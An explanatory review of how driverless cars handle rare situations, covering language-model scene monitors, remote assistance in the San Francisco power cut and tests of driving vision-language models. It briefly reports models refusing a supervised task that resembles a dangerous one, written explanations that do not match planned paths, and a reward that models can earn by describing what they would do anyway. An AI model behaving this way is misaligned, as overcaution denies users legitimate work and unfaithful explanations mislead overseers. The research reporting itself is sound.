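These scores can miss an unusual relationship between familiar objects, such as traffic lights being carried on a truck. Suppose one street image in ten contains a truck and one in five contains a traffic light. A detector that scores each object separately would flag neither. Even a detector that learns which objects appear together would not flag the pair, because trucks and traffic lights would share about one image in 50 by chance alone. A detector can flag the lights being on the truck only if its features represent how the objects relate to each other.

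The benchmarks don't test for this, because they define an anomaly by its category. RoadAnomaly uses objects that belong to none of the 19 categories in a standard set of street images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that Fishyscapes filters out images in which the anomaly is a bicycle or a child. This is presumably because these categories are familiar. A detector could therefore score perfectly on such benchmarks and still fail to flag a road worker holding a stop sign as unusual.

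### A language model as a monitor

To catch such combinations, Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to monitor a narrow driving system. The language model received a description of each scene and judged whether anything in it might confuse the driving system. It had no control over the car, unlike in designs where a language model chooses the path.

The test used 69 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Twenty had ordinary stop signs or traffic lights, 16 had a stop sign pictured on a billboard or poster, and 18 had a truck carrying a traffic light. In the remaining 15, something strange, such as an elephant or a boat, was in the next lane. The driver was a simple hand-written program that stopped for any stop sign its camera detected and judged the colour of a traffic light by its most common coloured pixels. The edge cases made it stop in dangerous places, including the middle of intersections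 and the freeway.

The monitor received two observations per second. An object detector turned each image into a list of objects with some context, such as "near the road". OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model of the time, then reasoned step by step about whether anything on the list could cause unsafe behaviour. Elhafsi and colleagues found that it recognised semantic anomalies effectively and that its explanations generally agreed with human judgement. They also ran a conventional detector that measured the recognition network's uncertainty. The two methods were good at finding different types of anomaly.

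This was a favourable test, because the driver's weaknesses were ones a person would guess. The monitor had no access to the driver's internal workings, so it could only flag what seemed likely to confuse drivers in general. When Elhafsi and colleagues used it with a robot arm controlled by a trained network, its comments still matched human expectations, but the network often failed in ways that made no sense to a person. Trained driving networks can fail in this way too. PlanT 2.0, for example, failed at a construction site with no traffic cones, a situation most people would find clear.

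A better language model doesn't always solve the problem either. In the test described earlier, GPT-4o labelled a stop sign on a billboard as normal. Monitors also raise false alarms. A monitor that checked twice a second and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary scenes would raise about 72 false alarms an hour.

Delay is also a problem. At 45 mph, a car travels about 10 metres between checks half a second apart, and a large model that writes out its reasoning may need several more seconds. In Tempe, a monitor would have had about three seconds to receive the scene, reason about it and trigger braking.

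*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) deals with the delay by splitting the work between two models. A fast detector uses a small language model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which it compares with stored lists for ordinary scenes. This is again a distance score, but it reflects meaning as well as appearance. If the scene is too far from all the stored ones, a larger model works out what to do. Until it finishes, the planner keeps fallback options open, such as stopping or pulling over.

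The fast comparison was generally more accurate than slow reasoning by GPT models. On the billboard and truck scenes, though, its accuracy depended on a good description. With only the raw list of detected objects, it did not beat GPT-4V, which could look at the image itself. If the description mentions a truck and a traffic light but not that the truck is carrying the light, the language model has the same problem as the older detectors.

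### What can the car do after an alarm?

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct. If only one alarm in 530 is real, responding to all of them makes sense only if the harm avoided in the real case is more than 530 times the harm a needless response does. That may be true of slowing slightly for a moment, but it's less likely for an emergency stop on a freeway, where a following driver may not react in time.

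Slowing down is a good first response because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that slows from 45 to 30 mph needs less than half the braking distance, and a slower monitor or a person has more time to assess the scene. But slowing is not always enough. Waymo's car slowed for flood water and then drove into it.

If the car can't continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, usually by parking at the side of the road. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, the emergency systems of the Chinese company Pony.ai brought its cars to the roadside. A remote worker then spent hours checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers, as Wong reports in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. Trucks driven by the US company Aurora's automated system also pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre if a request for help gets no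 response, according to Aurora (2026).

These plans assume that a car can find a safe place to stop in a situation it doesn't understand. Cruise's car in San Francisco failed at this when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. A parked car can also block other vehicles, such as fire engines. What counts as minimal risk therefore depends on the surroundings.

A company can also keep its cars away from a hazard by narrowing the operational design domain, as Waymo did after its flood and freeway incidents. This works only if someone knows about the hazard beforehand, or at least learns of it from the first incident.

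ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer should make the known hazards acceptably safe, actively search for unknown ones, and give evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazards is acceptably low. The developer should also keep monitoring the cars on the road for hazards it missed. The standard leaves developers to set and justify the numerical target for acceptable risk.

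A developer can't write a specific test for a hazard that nobody has thought of, but it can hide a whole category of hazards from its engineers and training data, then test whether the car detects them and responds safely. This gives some evidence about how the car will handle unknown hazards, as long as the hidden ones are not much easier than those it will meet on the road.

### When does remote assistance work?

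When a car can't resolve a situation, it can ask a person for help. At Pony.ai, for example, a worker may see that a traffic officer is diverting vehicles around a temporary closure and tell the car to take another route. The car then plans and drives the manoeuvre itself. Waymo's staff also give only advice, which the car can reject, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

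Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if the car recognises when to ask for help, and the remote assistant understands the situation and has enough time and control to resolve it. The assistant must also rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the car often can't correct them.

A car that can ask for help still has to detect when it needs it. The Waymo cars in Phoenix that missed the freeway closure signs had nothing to trigger a request, because their software treated the road as open, so more staff would not have prevented the error.

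The current view from the car's cameras may not be enough for remote staff to understand the situation. Someone who joins when the car is already stuck may not know that it passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier, or that a pedestrian lying on the ground was hit and did not just trip. Koopman therefore suggests that staff may need to review what happened before the car asked for help. That can take tens of seconds, which uses up the time they have to help.

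Companies respond to the worry about mistakes by pointing out that their cars will refuse unsafe advice. Waymo's answer to a US senator's questions describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car can make this check because it can measure where the cyclist is. But if it requests help because it can't tell whether a light is red, it has no good way to recognise a wrong answer.

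A federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In its school bus recall, Waymo blamed a faulty prediction in the software. Changing that prediction would not stop remote workers from giving cars incorrect information.

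The senator's report also identifies transmission delay as a risk. It found typical one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But such delays matter much less if the car keeps driving itself while it waits for advice. The greater danger is probably the wait for a person to become free, which can last minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

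On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars were built to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker that it could go, and waited for the reply. Around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

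The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they needed outside help to proceed. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked fire crews and public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

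The city's records also suggest that the trouble began earlier and lasted longer than the surge in requests. Firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., although Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service by refusing new passengers, which does not clear the cars already in the street.

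The cars met one of Koopman's four conditions, knowing when to ask, but they asked more often than necessary. They recognised the dark signals, had the right rule for them, and crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. In a large fleet, unnecessary requests became dangerous because they delayed the answers to necessary ones.

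Remote assistance is affordable because many cars can share a few workers, as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 will need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so 70 workers would almost never all be busy. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason, so the assumption of independence fails and 70 workers can't help them all promptly.

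Yet the number of dark signals alone doesn't seem to explain the backlog. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 6 p.m., that would be about 20 a minute. Seventy workers who each needed half a minute per request could answer 140 a minute, or about seven requests per crossing. Perhaps the requests came in sharp peaks or took much longer to answer, or few workers were available. Poor connections may also have contributed, since the outage knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If so, extra staff would do little for cars that couldn't reach them.

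Even a remote worker who answers at once may not understand the situation well enough to help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam can require moving the cars in a certain order, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately. Neither Waymo nor the city reported mistaken advice in its account of that day.

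Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems mostly right, since a person watching the whole fleet could have suspended the service hours earlier. But the software also contributed, because it made the cars wait for a reply however long it took. Waymo had also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to its hotline during another emergency in the city without getting an effective response.

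Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there request help less often. This should help in the next power cut, but it is much less certain to help in an earthquake, which might also damage roads and phone networks. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

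California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also give a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave an area that officials declare off limits in an emergency, according to The Robot Report. The 30-second limit does not apply to a car waiting at a dark junction for advice.

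### How many people support the cars?

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its remote workers are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Pony.ai reported one worker for every 20 cars in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year, according to Human Progress.

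Wong cites a lower estimate by Goldman Sachs of six vehicles per remote worker today, rising to 26 by 2035. It may be lower partly because it counts all employees instead of only those on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40-hour weeks, which would give Waymo roughly ten cars per employee.

None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would reveal how often its cars receive help. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen considerably and that its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone replies. The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on how often staff help the cars. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars drive about four million miles in that time, or 340 miles for each hour of work. If each reply took half a minute and the staff never paused, they could answer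 one request every three miles. The real frequency is presumably far lower, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether a car gets help every ten miles or every thousand.

The service has also grown since February, when Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week in all its cities. In September, it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If requests per mile fall as quickly as mileage grows, the same staff can handle the requests on ordinary days. In a city-wide emergency, the peak number of requests depends on how many cars are in the affected area and how many of them need an answer before they can move.

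## Does general world knowledge help in unfamiliar situations?

A remote worker can often help a stuck car because people know what a road closure or a police officer's signal is for. Vision-language models could put some of this knowledge into the car itself. In several tests, driving models built on them do better in rare situations, but few of these tests let the car act on its decisions. The explanations these models write also have little influence on where the car goes.

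### What a car could know about a mattress

A system trained only on driving data that contains no fallen mattresses may detect one only as an obstacle of a certain size. A vision-language model has probably been trained on thousands of images of mattresses, along with text that describes them as soft and light. A funeral procession is a harder case because each car in it looks ordinary. In many American states, the cars may legally follow the lead car through a red light, and a model is more likely to learn this from text than from a few recordings of traffic.

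In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, written for the driverless-car developer Motional, Kannan (2026) argues that a car has to think through new situations with common sense, as a human driver would, because nobody can devise a protocol for every edge case.

General knowledge helps only if the model connects it to what the cameras show and changes the car's path as a result. For example, a model that can describe funeral processions perfectly when asked could still drive into the middle of one.

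### How a vision-language model becomes a driver

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such conversion in detail. It starts with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. The model processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of one, and turns a camera image into about 160 tokens.

NVIDIA then taught the model to drive, using 80,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 cities. Each path covers 6.4 seconds in 64 steps, and each step has an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns). That makes 128 tokens per path, so the model can learn to continue a driving scene with a path much as it learned to continue a sentence.

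In the next stage, the model learns to write a short explanation before the path. If $o$ stands for the camera images and the car's recent motion, $r$ for the explanation and $\tau$ for the path, the model learns the probability

$$P(r,\tau \mid o) = P(r \mid o)\,P(\tau \mid o, r).$$

The last factor contains both the images and the explanation, but the formula doesn't require the model to use the explanation. The model could predict the path from the images alone.

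Producing 128 tokens one after another is slow, so in the car a smaller network generates the path. It starts from random accelerations and curvatures $a_0$ and improves them step by step:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, o, r).$$

Here $v$ is the correction the network has learned to make. With a step size $\delta$ of 0.2, the path is ready after five steps. Hu and colleagues list other designs, in which the model writes coordinates as text, calculates them directly or picks one of several candidate paths.

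Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to generate a path and a 40-token explanation, compared with 29 milliseconds for the path alone. At 45 mph, a car travels about 1.4 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds.

### Explanations without hindsight

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises the explanations in earlier data sets because some give vague advice to be cautious, some cite irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some mention events that happen later in the clip. A model trained on the last kind learns a false cause, because the driver couldn't have been reacting to something that hadn't happened yet.

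NVIDIA's human labellers watch two seconds of video and note what might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. They then watch the next six seconds, choose what the driver did from a fixed list, and write an explanation using only the causes they had already noted. Models such as GPT-5 follow a similar procedure and label most of the 700,000 clips. GPT-5 also graded the results, and scored these explanations 133% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. It was partly grading work by itself or similar models, but its grades agreed with people's 92% of the time.

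### What Alpamayo-R1 gained

To measure the benefit, NVIDIA trained copies of the same model on the same clips. One copy learned only the paths. Another also learned short action labels, such as "gentle decelerate", and a third learned the written explanations. The table gives the average distance in metres between the human driver's path over six seconds and the closest of six paths the model proposed. The tests were open-loop and used regions NVIDIA kept out of the training data.

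| Test | Parameters | Path only | With action labels | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary scenes, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary scenes, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging scenes, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The explanations helped in every test, and in the challenging scenes they reduced the error by 12.7%. But the short labels, which explain nothing, achieved about half of that reduction. Giving the path-only model its route reduced the error in ordinary scenes by 14%. The error measure also counts only the closest of six proposed paths, which favours a model that proposes varied paths, even though a car can drive only one.

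Every copy had the same pretraining, so this comparison measures the value of the explanations and gives little evidence about general pretraining. The explanations may still supply some world knowledge, since a large general-purpose model wrote most of them.

NVIDIA also ran a closed-loop test in 75 difficult simulated scenes. The car left the road in 17% of them with the path-only model and in 11% with Alpamayo-R1, which is reasonable evidence of better driving. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scene, and the margins of error are two to three percentage points. The simulated traffic replayed its recorded movements whatever the car did. The results also leave out incidents where the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, so they may miss some of the worst compounding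 errors.

Finally, a test car drove through city traffic with Alpamayo-R1 without human intervention. This was a demonstration rather than a measured trial.

### Later models and their use

NVIDIA has since released larger versions. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and learned from about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations. In closed-loop simulation, the first public version scored 0.73, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50, with margins of about 0.1 on the last two scores. Most of the improvement therefore came before NVIDIA tripled the size of the model. Version 1.5 replaced the first version's vision-language model with a newer one of the same size and added further training by trial and error.

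NVIDIA also tests how well models reason in words about out-of-distribution scenes. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. Broad training seems to help a model explain an unfamiliar scene, which is only part of driving through it.

NVIDIA calls the Alpamayo models "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes", meaning that they are not meant to drive customers' cars themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026), developers can use them to label recordings, check other models, or train a smaller model that fits in a car. A smaller model trained to imitate Alpamayo's output on driving clips may pick up little of Alpamayo's knowledge about mattresses or funerals unless the clips include some.

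### Is it knowledge or better lessons?

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what the reasoning labels contribute. It used 20,000 clips from Motional's cars that Gemini 3.1 Pro had picked out as difficult and people had checked. A clip qualified only if something unusual changed how the car drove, so a strange object beside the road was not enough by itself.

Their open-loop score multiplies two safety factors, for avoiding collisions ($C$) and for staying on the drivable road ($D$), by a weighted average of progress ($P$), comfort ($K$) and resemblance to the recorded path ($H$):

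$$\text{score} = C\,D\,(0.3P + 0.2K + 0.5H).$$

| Planner | Language model | Score | Average path error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 55.65 | 2.05 |
| DiffusionDrive | No | 57.86 | 1.93 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 59.05 | 2.06 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, not trained on these clips | Yes | 50.45 | 2.93 |
| nuVLA, paths only | Yes | 64.98 | 1.94 |
| nuVLA, with labels for object positions and motion | Yes | 70.64 | 1.60 |
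| nuVLA, with labels explaining decisions | Yes | 70.91 | 1.68 |
| nuVLA, with both and labels for alternative actions | Yes | 73.09 | 1.56 |

Huang and colleagues built versions of a model, nuVLA, that differ only in their reasoning labels. The labels raised the score by about eight points even though the model wrote no explanations during the test, apparently by helping it learn more from each clip. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored slightly lower than its counterpart that did not (70.23 versus 70.91) and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 45 mph, a car would travel about 30 metres in those extra 1.5 seconds.

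Much of this gain doesn't seem to come from world knowledge. Labels that only describe where nearby objects are and how they move produced 70% of it on their own. General-purpose models are weak at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 70% of the multiple-choice questions on geometry and motion correctly, but when it had to give an object's coordinates, it was right less than 3% of the time. Such a model may recognise a mattress but badly misjudge how far away it is.

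A language model also does not guarantee a better planner. DiffusionDrive has no language model, but it scored almost as high as AutoVLA and had a smaller path error, about the same as that of nuVLA without reasoning labels. Alpamayo 1.5 came last, but it avoided collisions as often as DiffusionDrive and lost points mainly because its paths looked less like the recorded ones.

These clips were also more familiar to the models than "long tail" suggests. nuVLA had trained on 17,000 clips of similar rare events, so many of the test clips were inside its training distribution by Schmidt and colleagues' definition. When Huang and colleagues trained the path-only version on everyday driving from NAVSIM instead, its score fell from 64.98 to 52.63. Both versions used the same pretrained vision-language model, so its general knowledge did not make up for the missing clips. Different cameras may account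 for part of the drop.

Waymo's end-to-end data set contains another 22 hours of long-tail driving. A reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 end-to-end driving challenge. *Alpamayo-R1* cites this win as evidence that reasoning helps in the long tail. But contestants differ in data, size and training, so a win can't show which of these was responsible.

### Rare scenes from a new data set

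*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) tested models on scenes from a data set they had not trained on. The data set contains 1,000 recordings of roadworks, accidents, bad weather and other uncommon driving situations. A model's planned path scores up to 10 points if it resembles an expert's, 7 if only the speed is wrong, 4 if it is safe but ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 if it ends in a crash.

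Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.69. Two older end-to-end planners without a language model, UniAD and DMAD, scored 3.29 and 3.52, both better than AutoVLA's 3.13. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Most of the reasoning models they tested did, but reasoning may not be the cause. The Alpamayo models were trained on at least 80,000 hours of driving, while UniAD was trained on nuScenes, which contains less than six hours.

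The scores of general-purpose models are better evidence that world knowledge helps. Gemini 3.6 Flash (4.18) and GPT-5.6 Luna (4.05) both beat the older planners without any driving-specific training. However, scores in this range are typical of a path that is safe but goes the wrong way. The older planners may also have scored lower partly because the cameras were unfamiliar to them, which is unrelated to understanding roadworks.

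The test was also open-loop. Wagner and colleagues checked their scoring method against a closed-loop simulator and found a correlation of 0.59, so the method accounts for about a third of the variation in closed-loop results. SimLingo, which includes a language model, still failed in closed loop when it faced *Fail2Drive*'s wall with a road printed on it.

A planner can also adapt to a new place without general knowledge. The planner that adapted to Singapore by practising on the local map had no language model. Such practice may be enough for learning which side of the road to drive on and how the junctions are shaped, but a map doesn't show events such as funeral processions.

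### Does the written reasoning determine the path?

If a model's knowledge influences its planned path through its written reasoning, the car should do what the text describes. Wagner and colleagues checked this for ten models by using a small classifier to identify four steering and acceleration actions in each explanation, then comparing these with the planned path.

All four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model, and in 14% for Alpamayo 2. This measure is strict, because Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched 56% of the time, and four independent matches at that rate would occur in only about 10% of scenes. But 56% is also low for predicting the car's actions from the text.

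When a model's text and its planned path disagreed, the text was usually better. Wagner and colleagues replaced each model's path with a simple simulation of the actions described in its text, and eight of the ten models improved. These eight had apparently identified roughly the right actions but failed to turn them into a good path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, the best planners in the test, whose paths were better than their explanations.

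Wagner and colleagues then interfered with the explanations. Hiding them from the part of Alpamayo 2 that generates the path barely changed the model's score, from 5.06 to 5.10. Turning them into nonsense made both Alpamayo models moderately worse. The explanations therefore have some effect, but the path depends mostly on the images. In the notation used above, $P(\tau \mid o, r)$ is close to $P(\tau \mid o)$.

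This agrees with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose model benefited from reasoning labels in training but not from writing out its reasoning while driving. It also means a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the car has understood the scene in a way that will affect its driving.

Training can improve the agreement between a model's explanations and its paths. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers and learns from a score for each. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the paths fell from 62% to 53%, and the paths became slightly less accurate. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, agreement rose to 85% and the path error fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

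A model can also earn this reward by describing the path it would have taken anyway, so agreement doesn't prove that the explanation causes the path. The effect may not hold in other tests. Alpamayo 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its text and path fully agreed in only 16% of Wagner and colleagues' scenes.

### Learning about the world from video

Vision-language models learn mainly from text and still images, which contain little information about how things move, whereas video models learn by predicting what happens next. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a general video model with 5 billion parameters to driving. It first predicts the next four seconds of video, then works out how the car would have to move to produce that video.

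DriveWAM's average path error over four seconds was 0.83 metres, compared with 1.44 for Alpamayo 1.5, on 1,000 recorded clips from which Shi and colleagues had filtered out the simple scenes. DriveWAM had trained on about 560 hours of driving, less than 1% of Alpamayo's total. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Alpamayo, though, because both models had only the front camera, while Alpamayo 1.5 normally uses four cameras, and because Shi and colleagues had chosen DriveWAM's training clips in a similar way to the test clips.

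They also ran a fairer test, using the same network and driving data but starting from random values instead of the pretrained video model. The error rose from 0.83 to 1.10 metres, so pretraining on general video had reduced it by about a quarter. This is clearer evidence that knowledge from outside driving helps than any of the comparisons between finished products, although the test was again open-loop. The benefit depended on continuing to train the network on video prediction while it learned to drive. Without this continued training, the error was 1.23 metres, worse than with no pretraining.

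DriveWAM also uses an unmodified vision-language model, which suggests actions such as yielding or merging based on the latest image. Replacing a fixed text with these suggestions reduced the error from 0.92 to 0.83 metres. Part of the gain may come from route information, because the vision-language model receives the planned route and the fixed text apparently did not include it. In NVIDIA's test, adding the route had produced a larger gain than this.

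Video and text could teach a car different things. A model might learn from video that a mattress on a roof rack flaps before it comes loose, or that a child who runs behind a van usually comes out on the other side. It would be much harder to learn from video why a line of cars keeps going through a red light. Text can state the rule that allows this, but it describes movement only roughly.

*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that plans half a second ahead, generates an image of what the car would then see, reasons about the dangers in that image and revises its plan.

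A model with both kinds of knowledge may still make little use of its cameras. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, report that existing models of this combined type planned only slightly worse without image information. One likely reason is that everyday driving is predictable. Wagner and colleagues report that driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes. A model can often guess such a path from the car's speed and route, but it could not detect a mattress in the lane from either.

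## What goes wrong when a model applies general knowledge where it does not fit?

Answers to questions about driving can be as easy to guess as a car's path. A model that has learned from text that drivers switch on their headlights in fog can recommend headlights without checking whether the image shows any fog. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that vision-language models often answer this way. Models also report hazards that aren't there, apply conventions that don't hold on the road ahead, and sometimes refuse a supervised task because it resembles a dangerous one.

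### Answering without looking

A *language prior* is a model's tendency to give the usual answer to a question, whatever the image shows. One way to measure it is to remove the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models questions about road scenes, using clean images, images with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, darkness or a failed camera) and completely black images. The table shows accuracy on two kinds of multiple-choice question, one about how another road user is moving and one about what the car carrying the camera will do next.

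| Model | Other road user, clean image | Other road user, black image | Own car, clean image | Own car, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
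| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |

On the questions about other road users, GPT-4o was as accurate with a black image as with a real one. The wording of the questions helped, because each one named the camera and the road user's position in the image, which a model can use to guess how the road user is probably moving. "Going ahead" is also a good guess. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer however the image was damaged and scored 50%. Even the best model scored only ten points higher than that with a clean image.

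The questions about the car's own behaviour are less informative. Each had four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and several models scored close to that even with a clean image, which left little room for their accuracy to fall.

A large drop in accuracy can be a good sign when the model is shown a black image. Qwen2-VL 72B fell from 60% to 23.5% on the first kind of question, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. It probably often declined to choose, which is sensible when there is nothing to see.

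Damaged images made people much less accurate but hardly changed most models' scores. The models were often answering without using the image, so their steady scores are not evidence of robustness. They could recognise the damage when asked about it (the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of bad weather about 70% of the time), but the ordinary questions didn't prompt them to take it into account. When the question mentioned the damage, many models became less accurate, with GPT-4o dropping 13 points on dark images, and some began to reply that the image was too poor to tell.

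GPT-4o kept more than 95% of its score on free-form questions about what the car should do when it was given no image. Another language model graded these answers, and advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene. *DriveAction* (2025), a benchmark of driving decisions, reports that accuracy fell by 3.3% on average without images, 4.1% without language input and 8.0% without either. It concludes that models need both images and language input, but such small losses suggest that many answers were predictable from what drivers usually do.

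Models that plan a path can have a similar weakness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) argues that they learn shortcuts from the text that accompanies a scene, which can describe the car's own motion. According to the summary of its experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), models could still plan well without images but planned worse without this text. This is closer to the copycat problem than to a misuse of general knowledge, because a car's current speed is not world knowledge.

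### Yes, no and not

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. With images, the models correctly answered 60.1% to 78.3% of the questions about weather and 63.7% to 80.2% of those about junctions. They often still gave confident driving advice when the image was blank.

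Models with the same accuracy can make very different errors. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, while SmolVLM got 85.8% of the "no" questions right but only 43.8% of the "yes" questions. These figures imply that a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 54%. In a car, SmolVLM's errors would mean omitting more than half of the precautions the weather called for. Moondream made the opposite error, repeatedly recommending unnecessary precautions in clear daylight, where it was right only 36.6% of the time.

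All six models did better at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suspect that the models associate darkness with the answer "yes", since most precautions make sense at night. That may explain Moondream's results, but SmolVLM also improved at night even though it tends to answer "no", so it must have made some use of the darkness in the image.

The researchers also generated foggy, rainy and snowy versions of clear scenes. On average, the models changed their answer in 29% of these comparisons, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Gangisetty and colleagues see this as too little sensitivity to the weather. But not every answer should change, since fog affects whether to use headlights and not the colour of a traffic light. The measure also counts changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so a higher rate is not necessarily better. PaliGemma changed its answers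 most often but was less accurate than three of the other models.

Results from negated questions are easier to interpret, because adding "not" should flip the correct answer. Rewording a weather question without changing its meaning left about 80% to 87% of answers the same. Adding "not" reduced the accuracy of five models to between 37% and 52%, which is about chance or worse. Only Qwen2.5-VL did better, at 73.4%.

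A model can score near 50% on negated questions by sometimes ignoring the word "not", rather than by guessing at random. If it always ignored "not", it would get a negated question right exactly when it got the original wrong. LLaVA-OneVision answered 78.3% of the original questions correctly, so it would score 21.7%. Its actual score of 44.2% is what one would expect if it ignored "not" about 60% of the time and was otherwise as accurate as before. The same calculation gives about 5% for Qwen2.5-VL. On a second set of questions, about the positions and movements of road users at junctions, even Qwen2.5-VL scored only 56.8%.

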